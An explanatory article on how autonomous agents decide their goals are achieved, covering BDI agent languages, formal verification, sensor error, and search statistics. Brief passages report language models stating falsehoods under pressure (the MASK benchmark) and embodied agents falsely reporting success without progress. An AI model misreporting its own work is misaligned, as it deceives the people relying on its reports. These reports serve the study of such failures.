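# How an autonomous agent concludes that its goal is achieved, and how to verify that it is right

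## What is the difference between achieving a goal and believing it achieved?

An autonomous agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, often while controlling a robot or a vehicle. It usually stops when it believes that it has reached the goal. It can base this belief only on sensor readings and its own records, and either can be wrong. Research on how agents form this belief, and how to check it, draws on robotics, logic and software verification, and more recently on tests of language models that carry out long tasks alone.

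*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard small example. A robot searches a building destroyed by an earthquake for a survivor. The ruins are divided into a grid containing at most one person, whom the robot's sensor can detect only from the same square. The robot may leave once it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty, and the paper proves that it never believes it may leave for any other reason. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot's beliefs about the ruins are true. If the sensor misses the person, the robot can follow its rules exactly, conclude that the area is empty, and leave the survivor behind.

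### The parts of the agent

The search robot is a BDI agent, meaning that its programmers wrote it in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement that the agent acts on as true and either stores in a list or derives from that list. Beliefs can be about the agent itself, other agents or the surroundings, and Dennis and colleagues call them "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect". A percept is a piece of information that the agent receives from its sensors or from the software that interprets them. The robot can learn that a person is in its square only from a percept, because it has no rule for deducing this.

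Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently acting on, each with a chosen plan. A plan specifies what to do when a particular goal comes up and certain beliefs hold. The robot has an achievement goal, which is a goal to bring about some state that the agent pursues until it believes the state holds. The program therefore decides when to stop by comparing the goal with the agent's beliefs, and never compares the goal with the actual state of the building.

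Beliefs are either present or absent, whereas sensors and motors work with continuous quantities. Engineers therefore often split the system in two. A control system runs the fast loops that steer a vehicle or fire a thruster, and a separate reasoning component chooses among goals and plans. In a satellite that Dennis and colleagues programmed, an abstraction engine connects the two. It converts a reading from the control system, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into a belief for the reasoning component, such as that a thruster is broken. It also passes commands back to the control system.

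Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes an even smaller example, a vehicle with only two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. However rich the sensor data, the reasoning component receives one of four inputs: obstacle, path, both or neither.

Whether the agent is right that its goal is achieved depends heavily on this translation. Someone has to choose how near the satellite must come to its assigned position before the abstraction engine adds the belief that it is close. If that choice is poor, the reasoning component can reason correctly from a belief it should not have received.

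### Four cases and two errors

Either the goal is met or it is not, and either the agent believes that it is met or it does not. For the search robot the combinations come out like this:

| | The agent believes the goal is met | The agent does not believe the goal is met |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is met | Correct stop: the robot leaves an empty building | Missed completion: the building is empty and the robot goes on searching |
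| The goal is not met | Premature conclusion: the robot leaves a survivor behind | The robot goes on searching, as it should |

An agent that concludes too early that its goal is achieved abandons the remaining work and has no reason to come back to it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which the language model Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a multi-stage research task without help. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a criterion for falsifying the hypothesis, but no experiment code, and it scored zero. The model certainly stopped too early, but it claimed only to have completed the first stage and said it was ready for its next instruction, so it's harder to say whether it had concluded that the whole task was done.

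An agent that doesn't recognise that it has achieved its goal may keep working, which wastes effort and sometimes does damage. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case in which an agent turns on a lamp as instructed, fails to recognise that this was the whole task, and keeps moving through the house. In the paper's tests in simulated houses, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those 399 it ran out of steps without reporting the result.

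A more harmful case comes from *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users. One agent added a new sheet in Excel but did not signal that it was done. It kept pressing the new-sheet control and filled the workbook with extra sheets. This is overshoot, in which an agent reaches its goal and then moves past it. Across all models, the study attributes 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1 percent) to termination failures. That count combines early stops with pointless continuation, so it doesn't show which error is more common.

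Analysts of agent logs use different names for roughly the same pair. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "premature termination" for when an agent stops before it has satisfied the required end conditions, and "termination miss" for when it keeps acting after it has produced its final answer. Neither definition mentions belief, which makes sense for a method that works from logs. "Termination miss" also differs slightly from missed completion, because it includes agents that carry on after giving a wrong final answer.

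Which error is worse depends on the job. For the search robot, concluding too early that it has finished is clearly worse. A designer can make this error less common with a stricter test for stopping, such as requiring two passes over every square, but the robot will then usually spend extra hours searching an empty building.

### The fact, the belief and the report

People who rely on an agent usually see its report rather than the state of the goal or the agent's beliefs. In the rescue example, the search robot sends a message with the survivor's position to a second robot, which lifts rubble. Whether a person is in that square is a fact about the building, the search robot's belief is an entry in its program, and the message is separate from both. The lifting robot adds the content of the message to its own beliefs, so if the search robot is wrong about the position, both robots are.

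Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two gaps separately in language models. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. The researchers first pressured the model to state something false. A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect, so they then asked it about the same matter several times without the pressure. They took a consistent answer as its belief and recorded no belief when the answers conflicted.

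Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60), so models with more accurate beliefs did not tend to state them more faithfully. These were models from early 2025 answering questions about matters such as the US poverty rate, so the figures don't show how faithfully today's agents report on their own work. Even so, an agent's mistaken beliefs should be distinguished from its misreporting, because a false report of success can come from a false belief honestly stated or from a true belief misreported, and the remedies differ.

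Chen and colleagues compare what an agent achieved with what it reported, but do not measure what it believed. Their agents see only a first-person image at each step, get no signal that an action has worked, and must end each episode with a report, which a fixed rule checks against the simulator's hidden state. One score records whether the agent reached the required state, and a second also requires a correct report. Among ten models they analysed closely, between 65 and 88 percent of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress on the task. The models may have misjudged the scene, or they may have used the report to end the episode regardless of what the scene looked like. Chen and colleagues say that their test cannot distinguish these explanations.

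With a BDI agent, the ambiguity largely disappears, because anyone with access to the program can look up what the agent believed when it sent the message.

Belief also differs from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the usual rule in the logic of knowledge that whatever someone knows is true, whereas beliefs can be false. Its example shows that knowledge also requires more than being right. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. A hen that clucks constantly is in the yard, and a dog that never barks is not. Zoe knows that the hen is there, but she does not know that the dog is absent, because the yard would sound the same if it were there.

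Suppose she takes the silence as proof that there is no dog. Her belief is true, but only by luck. The same goes for a search robot with a weak sensor that reports an empty building as empty. Its report belongs in the "correct stop" cell of the table, but the robot would have reported the same thing if someone had been under the rubble.

### Stating the requirement exactly

An agent can succeed once by luck, so the requirement on it has to cover every run it might have. Verification researchers write such requirements with a few symbols. They treat time as a sequence of steps and a run as the sequence of states that the agent and its surroundings pass through.

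- □p, read "always p", means that p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later step.
- B(p), read "the agent believes p", means that p is among the agent's beliefs or follows from them by its own rules. It leaves open whether p is true.

Adding B changes the meaning of a formula. ◇achieved means that the goal is eventually achieved, while ◇B(achieved) means that the agent eventually believes it is. A program can satisfy the second formula by adding the belief "achieved" at its first step, without doing any of the work. Lacking a belief also differs from believing the opposite. A robot that does not believe the area is empty does not necessarily believe it is occupied, since it may have no view yet. Missed completion requires only that the agent lacks the belief that it has succeeded.

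Dennis and colleagues choose to verify the properties that contain the belief operator B. They show that the agent eventually believes something good has happened, whereas an engineer would traditionally try to show that it eventually happens. They argue that this is more practical because an agent has a finite set of choices, while the effects of those choices in the world are typically infinite and no model captures them completely. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the system's decisions but not its external effects.

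What a user of the agent wants, though, is a link between belief and fact. A conclusion of success is sound if the agent draws it only when the goal is met in the world:

□(B(achieved) → achieved)

The formula means that at every moment, if the agent believes that its goal is achieved, then the goal is achieved. The implication holds automatically when the agent lacks the belief, so the formula rules out only the premature conclusion in the table. An agent that never concludes anything is therefore sound but useless. Ruling out missed completion as well requires a condition in the other direction, such as □(achieved → ◇B(achieved)), which means that whenever the goal is achieved, the agent sooner or later believes it. The "always" in the first formula also covers the time after the agent stops. If the agent still believes that its goal is achieved after someone has undone the work, the formula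 fails from then on.

The part inside the brackets has the same form as the rule that whatever someone knows is true. That rule follows from the meaning of "know", but the version for an agent's belief is a claim about one particular machine and can be false. Dennis and colleagues assume a version for the search robot: it believes that it can see a person if, and only if, the two are in the same square. The "only if" means that the belief is true whenever the robot holds it, and the "if" means that the robot does not miss anyone in its square.

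The main tool for checking such formulas is model checking, which automatically searches all possible runs of a program, or of a model of it, to test whether a stated property holds. For Dennis's two-plan vehicle, the search covers four combinations. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, it finds the combination in which the vehicle detects both an obstacle and a path and drives on. A search of the agent's program alone can determine whether ◇B(achieved) holds, because everything in that formula is inside the program. The formula for a sound conclusion also contains "achieved" with no B in front of it, and checking that requires a model of the building or an assumption about it.

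## How do an agent's rules conclude that a goal has been met?

Dennis and colleagues wrote the search robot's program in GWENDOLEN, a programming language for BDI agents. A plan in this language has a trigger, usually a new goal or belief, and a guard that lists the beliefs the agent must have or lack. Its body contains the steps the agent then carries out in order. A step may add or delete a belief, set a goal or send a command to the motors.

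The robot's goal, "leave", is an achievement goal, so the robot keeps picking plans for it until "leave" is among its beliefs. Only the robot's own plans can add this belief, not its sensors, so the programmer decides what counts as success by choosing which plans add it.

### The search, plan by plan

Five plans serve the goal:

| Guard: what the robot must believe or lack | Body: what it does, in order |
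|---|---|
| It has no belief about its position, and some square is unchecked | Adds "at" that square; commands the move |
| It believes it is at a square, has no belief that a person is there, cannot derive that the area is empty, and some other square is unchecked | Marks its square empty; deletes "at" that square; adds "at" the other square; commands the move |
| It believes it is at a square, has no belief that a person is there, cannot derive that the area is empty, and no square is unchecked | Marks its square empty; deletes "at" that square |
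| It believes it is at a square and that a person is there | Adds "found" |
| It can derive that the area is empty | Adds "leave" |

Dennis and colleagues tested the program on a three-by-three grid, but a row of three squares, A, B and C, is enough to show how it works. Suppose nobody is in any of them. At the start, the robot believes only that A, B and C are squares. A belief rule, which derives new beliefs from existing ones, makes a square "unchecked" if the robot is not at it and has no belief that it is empty or holds a person. All three squares qualify. The robot adds the belief "at A" and commands the move to A.

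The robot receives no percept of a person at A, so it marks A empty, replaces "at A" with "at B" and commands the next move. It does the same at B. At C it has nowhere left to go, but it can't derive that the area is empty because C isn't marked yet. It marks C empty and deletes "at C", which leaves it with no belief about where it is. Every square is now marked, so the robot derives that the area is empty and adds "leave".

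If a person is under the rubble at B, the sensor delivers the percept there and the robot adds the belief "found". That belief triggers another plan, which sends the person's position to the lifting robot. Finding the person also allows the robot to leave, so it never visits C.

### Deriving "empty" from missing beliefs

The conclusion that the area is empty comes from a belief rule one line long:

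`B area_empty :- ~(B square(X,Y) & ~B empty(X,Y))`

The sign `:-` means "if" and `~` means "not". The robot believes that the area is empty if, for each square it believes to be on the grid, it also believes that the square is empty. It works this out again each time it evaluates a guard that uses this belief, whereas "leave" is an ordinary entry that a plan adds to the list.

GWENDOLEN evaluates `~B` by the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the agent cannot derive from its stored beliefs as not believed. This is harmless by itself, because the agent does lack those beliefs. The robot's plans include a riskier step. When the robot is at a square and has no belief that a person is there, it adds the belief that the square is empty, moving from ¬B(person here) to B(no person here).

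That is safe only if the sensor never misses a person in the robot's own square. The program cannot distinguish an empty square from a sensor that has failed or has not yet reported, because the same entry is missing from the list in all three cases. A more cautious program could require a positive percept, such as "scan finished, nothing found", before marking a square. That would need a sensor that can report a completed scan, and the robot would get stuck on any square where the report never came.

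The rule also depends on the map. It checks only the squares on the robot's list, so a room missing from the list can't delay the conclusion. If the list starts empty, there is no square that the robot has failed to mark, so it satisfies the rule at once and adds "leave" without moving.

### Concluding from an action or from a sensor

The search robot's plan adds the belief "at B" before it commands the move to B, and no later step checks whether the robot arrived. The robot's belief about its position is therefore based on what it intends to do. If its wheels jam at A, it examines A again, sees nobody and marks B empty.

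According to Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, most BDI languages either suspend the whole agent until an action finishes or let it start the action and leave the programmer to track progress. Suspending the agent at least stops the search robot from drawing conclusions while it travels. If the agent keeps running, it could command the move to B, find no percept of a person and mark B empty while the robot is still at A. It could mark every square in the grid empty this way in a moment.

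Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square. Strictly, the program violates this assumption during every move that takes any time, because the robot's belief changes before its position does.

GWENDOLEN's "wait for" step would help, because it suspends a plan until the agent acquires a specified belief. If the plan included "wait for arrival" after the move command and added the "at" belief only after that, the agent would rely on a sensor for the robot's position.

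The lifting robot, which Dennis and colleagues describe in two versions, most clearly shows the choice between trusting an action and waiting for a sensor. Both versions adopt the goal of freeing the person when they receive the search robot's message. One concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. The other, whose code the paper prints, drives to the square and lifts rubble repeatedly until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. It then lifts the person and, once it believes it is holding them, adds the belief that they are free.

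The version that assumes its lifting worked is certain to conclude that the person is free, but this is weak evidence that they are, since they may be under more rubble than the robot moved. The version that waits for its sensors has evidence that the rubble is gone when it stops, but it may never stop. It keeps lifting until the "clear" percept arrives, which might not happen if the rubble is too heavy or the sensor is covered in dust. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove only that this version eventually intends to free the person or already believes them free, not that it eventually believes them free. For a rescue, waiting for the sensor is surely better, though a real robot would also need a rule for giving up and calling for help.

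The satellite program from the same paper uses a compromise. When pressure drops in one of a thruster's two fuel lines, the satellite switches to the other line, waits for the change to take effect and deletes the belief that the thruster is broken, without confirming the repair. If the pressure is still low, the next thruster reading restores the belief. The satellite can therefore act on the likely result of its repair and still correct its belief if the repair failed. This works because the engineers already had a sensor that regularly reports the pressure. The search robot has nothing comparable for the squares it has left.

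Stringer and colleagues propose a more general remedy. Each action would come with a list of its expected effects, and if these differed from what the agent perceived, the agent would mark the action as failed and look for a replacement. The procedure printed in their position paper needs refinement, because it compares expected and perceived effects while the action is still under way. Read literally, it would mark a rover's drive as failed when the rover was only halfway to its destination. The proposal also assumes that all reports reaching the system are correct, so it would detect a jammed wheel but not a faulty position sensor.

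### What "close to position" means

Waiting for a sensor raises a further problem when the goal concerns a continuous quantity, since no satellite ever sits exactly at its assigned coordinates. In the satellite program the abstraction engine decides when it is near enough, in these steps:

1. A state report arrives from the control system, with six numbers that include the satellite's three coordinates.
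2. The abstraction engine looks up the coordinates of the position the satellite is heading for and passes both sets to a function called `comp_distance`.
3. The function answers yes or no.
4. On a yes, the engine adds the belief "close to" that position to a list that it shares with the reasoning component.
5. The reasoning component, which has suspended its plan to wait for this belief, resumes and adds the belief "in position".

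The other three numbers in the state report appear to be velocities, and the distance calculation doesn't use them. A satellite passing quickly through its assigned place therefore counts as close to it, just as one at rest there does.

The reasoning component never handles a distance. It treats the satellite as in position when `comp_distance` returns yes. An engineer who changes the tolerance inside that function therefore changes the goal, even though every plan and belief rule stays the same. If the tolerance is too tight, the satellite may hover near its place indefinitely without concluding that it has arrived, and if the tolerance is too loose, the satellite stops early.

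Tolerances also add up when several agents cooperate. A separate coordinating agent, the leader, concludes that the formation is complete once the satellites report that they are holding their positions. If each satellite may be up to a distance r from its proper place, the gap between two neighbours can be wrong by up to 2r. An engineer who needs the gaps to be accurate to 10 metres must therefore set r at 5 metres or less. If someone set r at 10 metres instead, nothing in the leader's rules would show the mistake.

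In an earlier version of the design, a reader of the program can easily miss the tolerance. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*, programmed a satellite to hold a fixed place above the Earth. Its abstraction engine turns each location report into the belief "in" or "out", depending on whether the satellite is "within an acceptable distance" of where it should be. The test is a function in MatLab, an engineering computing environment, outside the agent's own rules, and the paper gives no figure for the acceptable distance. By contrast, the agent's program states the threshold for a broken thruster, which is a fuel pressure below 1. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the code makes it hard to see how location data turns into beliefs about position. The distance threshold deserves at least as much of a reviewer's attention as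 the agent's plans.

Once a sensor reading leads the satellite to believe it is in position, it commands the control system to hold that position and immediately adds the belief that it is doing so, based only on having issued the command. It then reports this to the leader. A satellite that the formation doesn't need gets the position "none" and believes at once that it is maintaining it. This is a reasonable way to let it finish, but the same belief can then mean either that a satellite has commanded its control system to hold a position or that it has no position to hold.

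### Goals that check and goals that do not

These conclusions matter only if the language compares them with the goal. GWENDOLEN does this for achievement goals, but it also has perform goals, which disappear once the agent has executed a plan for them. Dennis and colleagues note that perform goals have no built-in check for success. If the search robot's "leave" were a perform goal, the goal would disappear after the robot's first plan, which only sends it to the first square.

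Perform goals suit tasks that consist of doing something, and the satellite uses one to start joining a formation. The plan for that goal then sets achievement goals for reaching and holding a position, and the satellite checks whether those are met.

van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, put both kinds into one formal scheme. Each goal carries conditions that the agent tests against its beliefs, some while a plan is running and some when no plan is in progress. An achievement goal has a success condition s and a failure condition f, and the agent drops the goal when

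B(s ∨ f)

that is, when it believes that s or f holds. Until then it keeps making new plans, even if an earlier plan ran to its end without a hitch. In the standard version the agent tests the condition during the plan as well as after it, so it can stop halfway through if the goal is met early. A variant tests only between plans and so always completes the one it has begun.

In this scheme, a perform goal succeeds when its plan runs to completion without an error. The agent then adds the belief "succeeded" and drops the goal. If the plan fails, the agent tries again, which makes this rule stricter than GWENDOLEN's. The paper also mentions a rule laxer than both, under which a perform goal succeeds as soon as the agent has selected a plan for it. Programmers who move between languages should probably check which rule each one uses, because "the goal succeeded" could mean any of these.

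The scheme also has a gap in how it treats achievement goals. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues express the goal of reaching a state φ as ◇φ, which is about the world, but the condition that ends the goal is about the agent's beliefs. They say that fulfilling the goal also depends on good planning and on the environment, but it depends on those beliefs being true as well.

Some agent languages leave it to the programmer to check that a goal has been met. In AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, a goal starts a plan and ends when the plan finishes, whether or not the desired state has come about. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show how to add a check without changing the language. Their example is a robot that should go to location (X,Y) if its battery is more than 20 percent charged. The ordinary plan has one step, `go(X,Y)`. They add a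 second, `?l(X,Y)`, which checks whether the robot's beliefs include being at that location. If they don't, the plan fails.

This turns a procedural goal (to do something) into a declarative goal (to bring about a state). The full pattern adds the test to every plan for the goal. It also adds one plan that ends the pursuit immediately if the agent already believes the goal is achieved, and another that stops whatever plan is running when the agent comes to believe this.

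The final test works only if the percept arrives in time. If the location sensor is slow, the robot can reach its destination, fail the test and, in the basic pattern, give up a goal it has met. As an alternative, the documentation for Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter that Hübner and colleagues use, describes making a second plan wait until the agent believes the first has achieved its goal. It adds that the programmer should ensure that the first plan's action changes the environment in a way the agent will later perceive.

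Jason can also end a goal "with success" when the agent doesn't believe the goal has been achieved. In an example from Hübner and colleagues, a robot is going to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. If the owner changes their mind, the robot drops the goal, and the plan that depended on it continues as though the robot had reached the fridge. In another of their examples, a robot patrols a museum at night. It never believes its goal achieved, because nothing in the program adds that belief, but the goal ends with success at dawn. Both are sensible ways to stop working, but a log that recorded only whether goals succeeded would not show whether the first robot believed it had reached the fridge.

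The language GOAL builds the check in most deeply. de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, define an agent's state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the set of its beliefs and Γ the set of its goals. No goal in Γ may follow logically from Σ. After every action the language updates the beliefs and removes each goal that the new beliefs imply:

Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ}

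Here Σ′ and Γ′ are the beliefs and goals after the action, and the backslash means "without". The programmer doesn't have to write a test, so can't forget one. By default the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes the goal has been achieved, a policy called blind commitment. The programmer can also tell it to drop a goal for other reasons. The agent can't adopt a goal that it believes is already achieved, so if it wrongly believes that a door is shut, it can't take on the task of shutting it.

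The form of the goal also affects the test. An agent with two separate goals, to be at home and to be at the cinema, can meet them one after the other, and GOAL removes each one when the agent believes it has been met. A single goal with two parts, such as having the door shut and the light off, stays until the agent believes both are true at once. If a programmer splits that goal in two, the agent can shut the door, open it again to reach the light switch, and finish with the door open.

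In the paper's semantics, an agent's beliefs come entirely from its own actions. A run is a sequence of states joined by these actions, each defined as an update to the agent's beliefs, with no separate step for sensor input. If the programmer specifies that the action "shut the door" produces the belief that the door is shut, the agent drops the goal of shutting the door as soon as it performs the action, even if the door has jammed.

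## How can the conclusion be false when it is drawn?

The agent that concludes a jammed door is shut reasons validly, meaning that its conclusion would have to be true if all its premises were true. But its premise that the action "shut the door" always works is false.

The search robot can go wrong in the same way at six points. In each row of this table, the conclusion follows from the two premises, but one premise is false. In some rows, the robot has equipment, such as a heat sensor, that Dennis and colleagues' version lacks.

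| What goes wrong | False premise | True premise | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses a person at B | The sensor detects anyone in the robot's square | The sensor scanned B and detected nobody | B is empty |
| The wheels jam at A | Commanding a move to a square puts the robot there | The robot commanded a move to B | The robot is at B |
| A loose cable stops all readings at C | If someone were at C, a report would have arrived | No report has arrived | C is empty |
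| The tolerance is too loose | Anywhere within 5 metres of a square is close enough to search it | The robot is within 5 metres of B | The robot is close enough to search B |
| The robot tests for warmth, a proxy for a person | Anything as warm as a body is a person | Something at B (a boiler) is that warm | There is a person at B |
| Another robot sends a wrong message | Whatever the other robot reports is true | It reports that C is empty | C is empty |

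Dennis and colleagues also have to assume that the person stays still. Otherwise, the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already marked empty, making the robot's belief about that square false.

### Where the false premises come from

A robot can avoid mistaking missing information for a negative result if it records whether it actually looked. In *HEROIC*, Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a search team of one flying and one walking robot for places such as collapsed warehouses. If a robot can't get within 4 metres of a site, it reports the site as unreached, and the team doesn't count it as inspected. The walking robot marks ground as observed only when it is close enough for its detector to make out the target. The maximum distance is 13.8 metres for a standing person, 7.6 metres when rubble leaves 55 percent of the person visible, and 4.2 metres when 30 percent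 is visible. A robot that used the figure for a standing person while looking for someone mostly buried would mark a lot of ground as empty without having searched it properly.

Robots that have to find an object and stop beside it often conclude in tests that they have arrived when they are still too far away. *AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three simulated runs in which the agent claimed to have arrived at a chair from about 1.83 metres away, when the limit was 1.6 metres. In a case from *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the controller confirmed arrival 0.73 metres from a bookcase, when the limit was 0.25 metres. How much this matters depends on the job. At 0.73 metres, a robot is arguably close enough to point out the bookcase but probably too far away to take down a book.

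A proxy can mislead even when the agent measures it correctly. *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026) describes a drone that could recognise its target with high confidence and stop while still too far away. The drone's confidence in identifying an object was a poor indicator of how close the object was. Only 42 percent of the runs that the drone chose to end met the success criterion. The lifting robot also relies on a proxy in the version where it concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble.

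Messages spread errors from one agent to the next. The lifting robot, for example, adopts whatever the search robot reports. When Dennis and colleagues prove a property of the two robots together, they assume that every message arrives, but a message that arrives can still be false. Chauhan and colleagues are more careful. A message can send one of their robots to look at a place, but the robot may declare that it has arrived only after it detects the target itself, at close range, from at least two positions.

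In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent stops too early because its premises are false or because it decides badly from true ones. Their agent had to find a named kind of object in a simulated home and stop within 0.25 metres of a spot with a clear view of it. They trained the same model twice, once on camera images alone and once on images plus text that correctly stated which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. With the text, success over the same 3,000 episodes rose from 52 to 89 percent, and stops in the wrong place fell from 690 to zero.

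In practice the agent has to work out that text from its camera. Liu and colleagues traced the causes of their finished system's 703 failures. In 241 of them the agent stopped because it wrongly judged that the goal was in view, and in 183 it underestimated the distance to a goal it could see. It reached the goal but failed to notice it in only 62. *PSG-Nav* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which 37.5 percent of failures came from stopping at the wrong object and 22.3 percent from not recognising the right one nearby.

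False alarms are therefore a serious risk for the search robot too. If it mistakenly detects someone at B, it leaves without visiting C. Zhang and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that made this kind of mistake. In two of five attempts to reach the larger of two bins, it stopped at a water bucket instead.

Robots in these tests also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the target isn't in the area when it is. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports cases in which the robot ran out of unexplored places without finding its target. These made up 2.9 percent on one set of scanned buildings and 1.8 percent on another, mostly because the target never came into view or the robot didn't detect it when it did.

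### What one clean sweep is worth

A real sensor misses some people, and the premise that the sensor detects anyone in the robot's square does not allow for this. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone is in the building, and that one sweep misses a person 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that the sensor never gives a false alarm, as *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) also assumes.

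Imagine 1,000 such buildings. In the 500 that hold a person, the sweep finds nobody in 50. In the 500 empty ones, it finds nobody in all 500. So of the 550 buildings that the robot would call empty, 50 hold a person, which is about 9 percent. In general, if p is the chance that someone is there before the sweep and m is the miss rate, then

P(person | nothing detected) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

which here is 0.05/0.55. If the robot sweeps all 550 again and the misses are independent, it overlooks 5 of the remaining 50 people. That leaves 5 in 505, or about 1 percent (0.005/0.505).

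The chance that a target is still present after a clean sweep depends on both the starting chance and the sensor's miss rate. With the same sensor, one clean sweep leaves a chance of about 1 percent if the starting chance was 10 percent, but 47 percent if it was 90 percent. The perception models that Liu and colleagues compared missed a visible goal in 4 to 30 percent of camera frames. Chauhan and colleagues put their detector's chance of detecting a target that is present at only 60 percent, even at close range. If the starting chance is 50 percent, one clean look with that detector leaves a 29 percent chance that a target is present, and three clean looks leave 6 percent if the looks are independent.

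At night, a drone search that detects no one can be almost worthless as evidence that no one is there. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested software that detects people in drone images, with its settings fixed using clear daytime images. On 300 real night images, it found 2 of the 759 people. At that miss rate, detecting no one lowers a 50 percent chance that someone is there to 49.9 percent. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the operator can't tell from the output that the software is missing people, because its output for an image with undetected people looks the same as for an empty one.

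Even a searcher that knows exactly how accurate its sensor is can be wrong about how well the search is going. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) compares the searcher's own estimate of the chance of detecting the target with the true chance, which depends on where the target actually is. If a search robot thinks a person is much more likely to be at B than at C and spends most of its time at B, its estimate will be high, but a person at C has a poor chance of being found. Hong proves that both probabilities approach 100 percent as the search continues under the best plan. This holds only if enough searching would detect the target wherever it is, which may not be true for someone behind a solid wall of rubble.

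An agent that uses probabilities instead of all-or-nothing beliefs still needs true premises. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes a robot at position 0 that is looking for coffee at position 2. The robot believes that it may have started at position 1. When it tries to move one unit, it stays where it is half the time and can't tell whether it has moved. After one try, it is really at 0 or 1. At position 1 its sensor wrongly reports coffee 10 percent of the time, but the robot assumes that the sensor is perfect. If it gets that report, it applies the rules of probability correctly, but because of this false assumption it becomes certain that it has reached the coffee.

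### Why a second sweep may add nothing

The chance falls from 9 percent to 1 percent only if the second sweep is as likely to find the person as the first was. If rubble hid the person the first time and the robot takes the same route with the same sensor, the rubble will hide them again. If every miss has this cause, the second sweep finds nobody new and the chance stays at 9 percent.

Usually some misses have a cause that affects every sweep, and others happen by chance. Suppose that of every 100 people, rubble permanently hides 5 and the sensor misses another 5 by chance. The first sweep still misses 10 percent. The second finds nearly all the people missed by chance but none of those hidden by rubble, so the probability that the "empty" building holds a person falls only to 5 percent. Further sweeps cannot bring it below about 4.8 percent.

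The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how a shared cause of failure can weaken the evidence from two sources. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, gave each beacon an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The ships' chance of hearing at least one beacon was then 92 percent if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 72 percent if the crash would have destroyed both or neither, and the paper settled on 77 percent.

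The wreck lay in the area the ships had covered. Searchers found it in April 2011 with sonar, which doesn't need a working beacon. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a full battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed, in which case more listening would not have found the wreck.

Stone and colleagues had lowered the probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered, but not to zero. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) notes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed that it couldn't be in an area already searched. The search robot's program makes that inference when it marks a square empty. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) says it would have been better still to calculate the chances of beacon failure and of each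 location together. Silence from the beacons would then count partly as evidence that the wreck is elsewhere and partly as evidence that the beacons are dead.

A second sweep helps most when it changes whatever made the first one miss someone. If rubble blocked the view, that could mean looking from the other side or listening for voices. Changing the detection software may not be enough. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran three detectors with quite different designs on images darkened to the level of dim dusk, and none of them found anyone.

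### How strict the test should be

A stricter test makes premature conclusions less common, but it also makes the agent more likely to miss that its goal is achieved. Suppose a search robot's sensor misses a person on 10 percent of sweeps and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of sweeps of an empty building, and any alarm keeps the robot searching. If the robot needs one clean sweep to leave, it leaves behind 10 percent of the people who are there and wrongly stays in 5 percent of empty buildings. If it needs two clean sweeps in a row and the errors are independent, it leaves behind only 1 percent of the people but wrongly stays in almost 10 percent of empty buildings.

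The same tension arises when a robot decides whether it has found someone. *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a simulated rescue robot that confirms a victim only after repeated sightings, mainly to avoid counting one person twice. A victim the robot glimpses only once through a gap could go unconfirmed.

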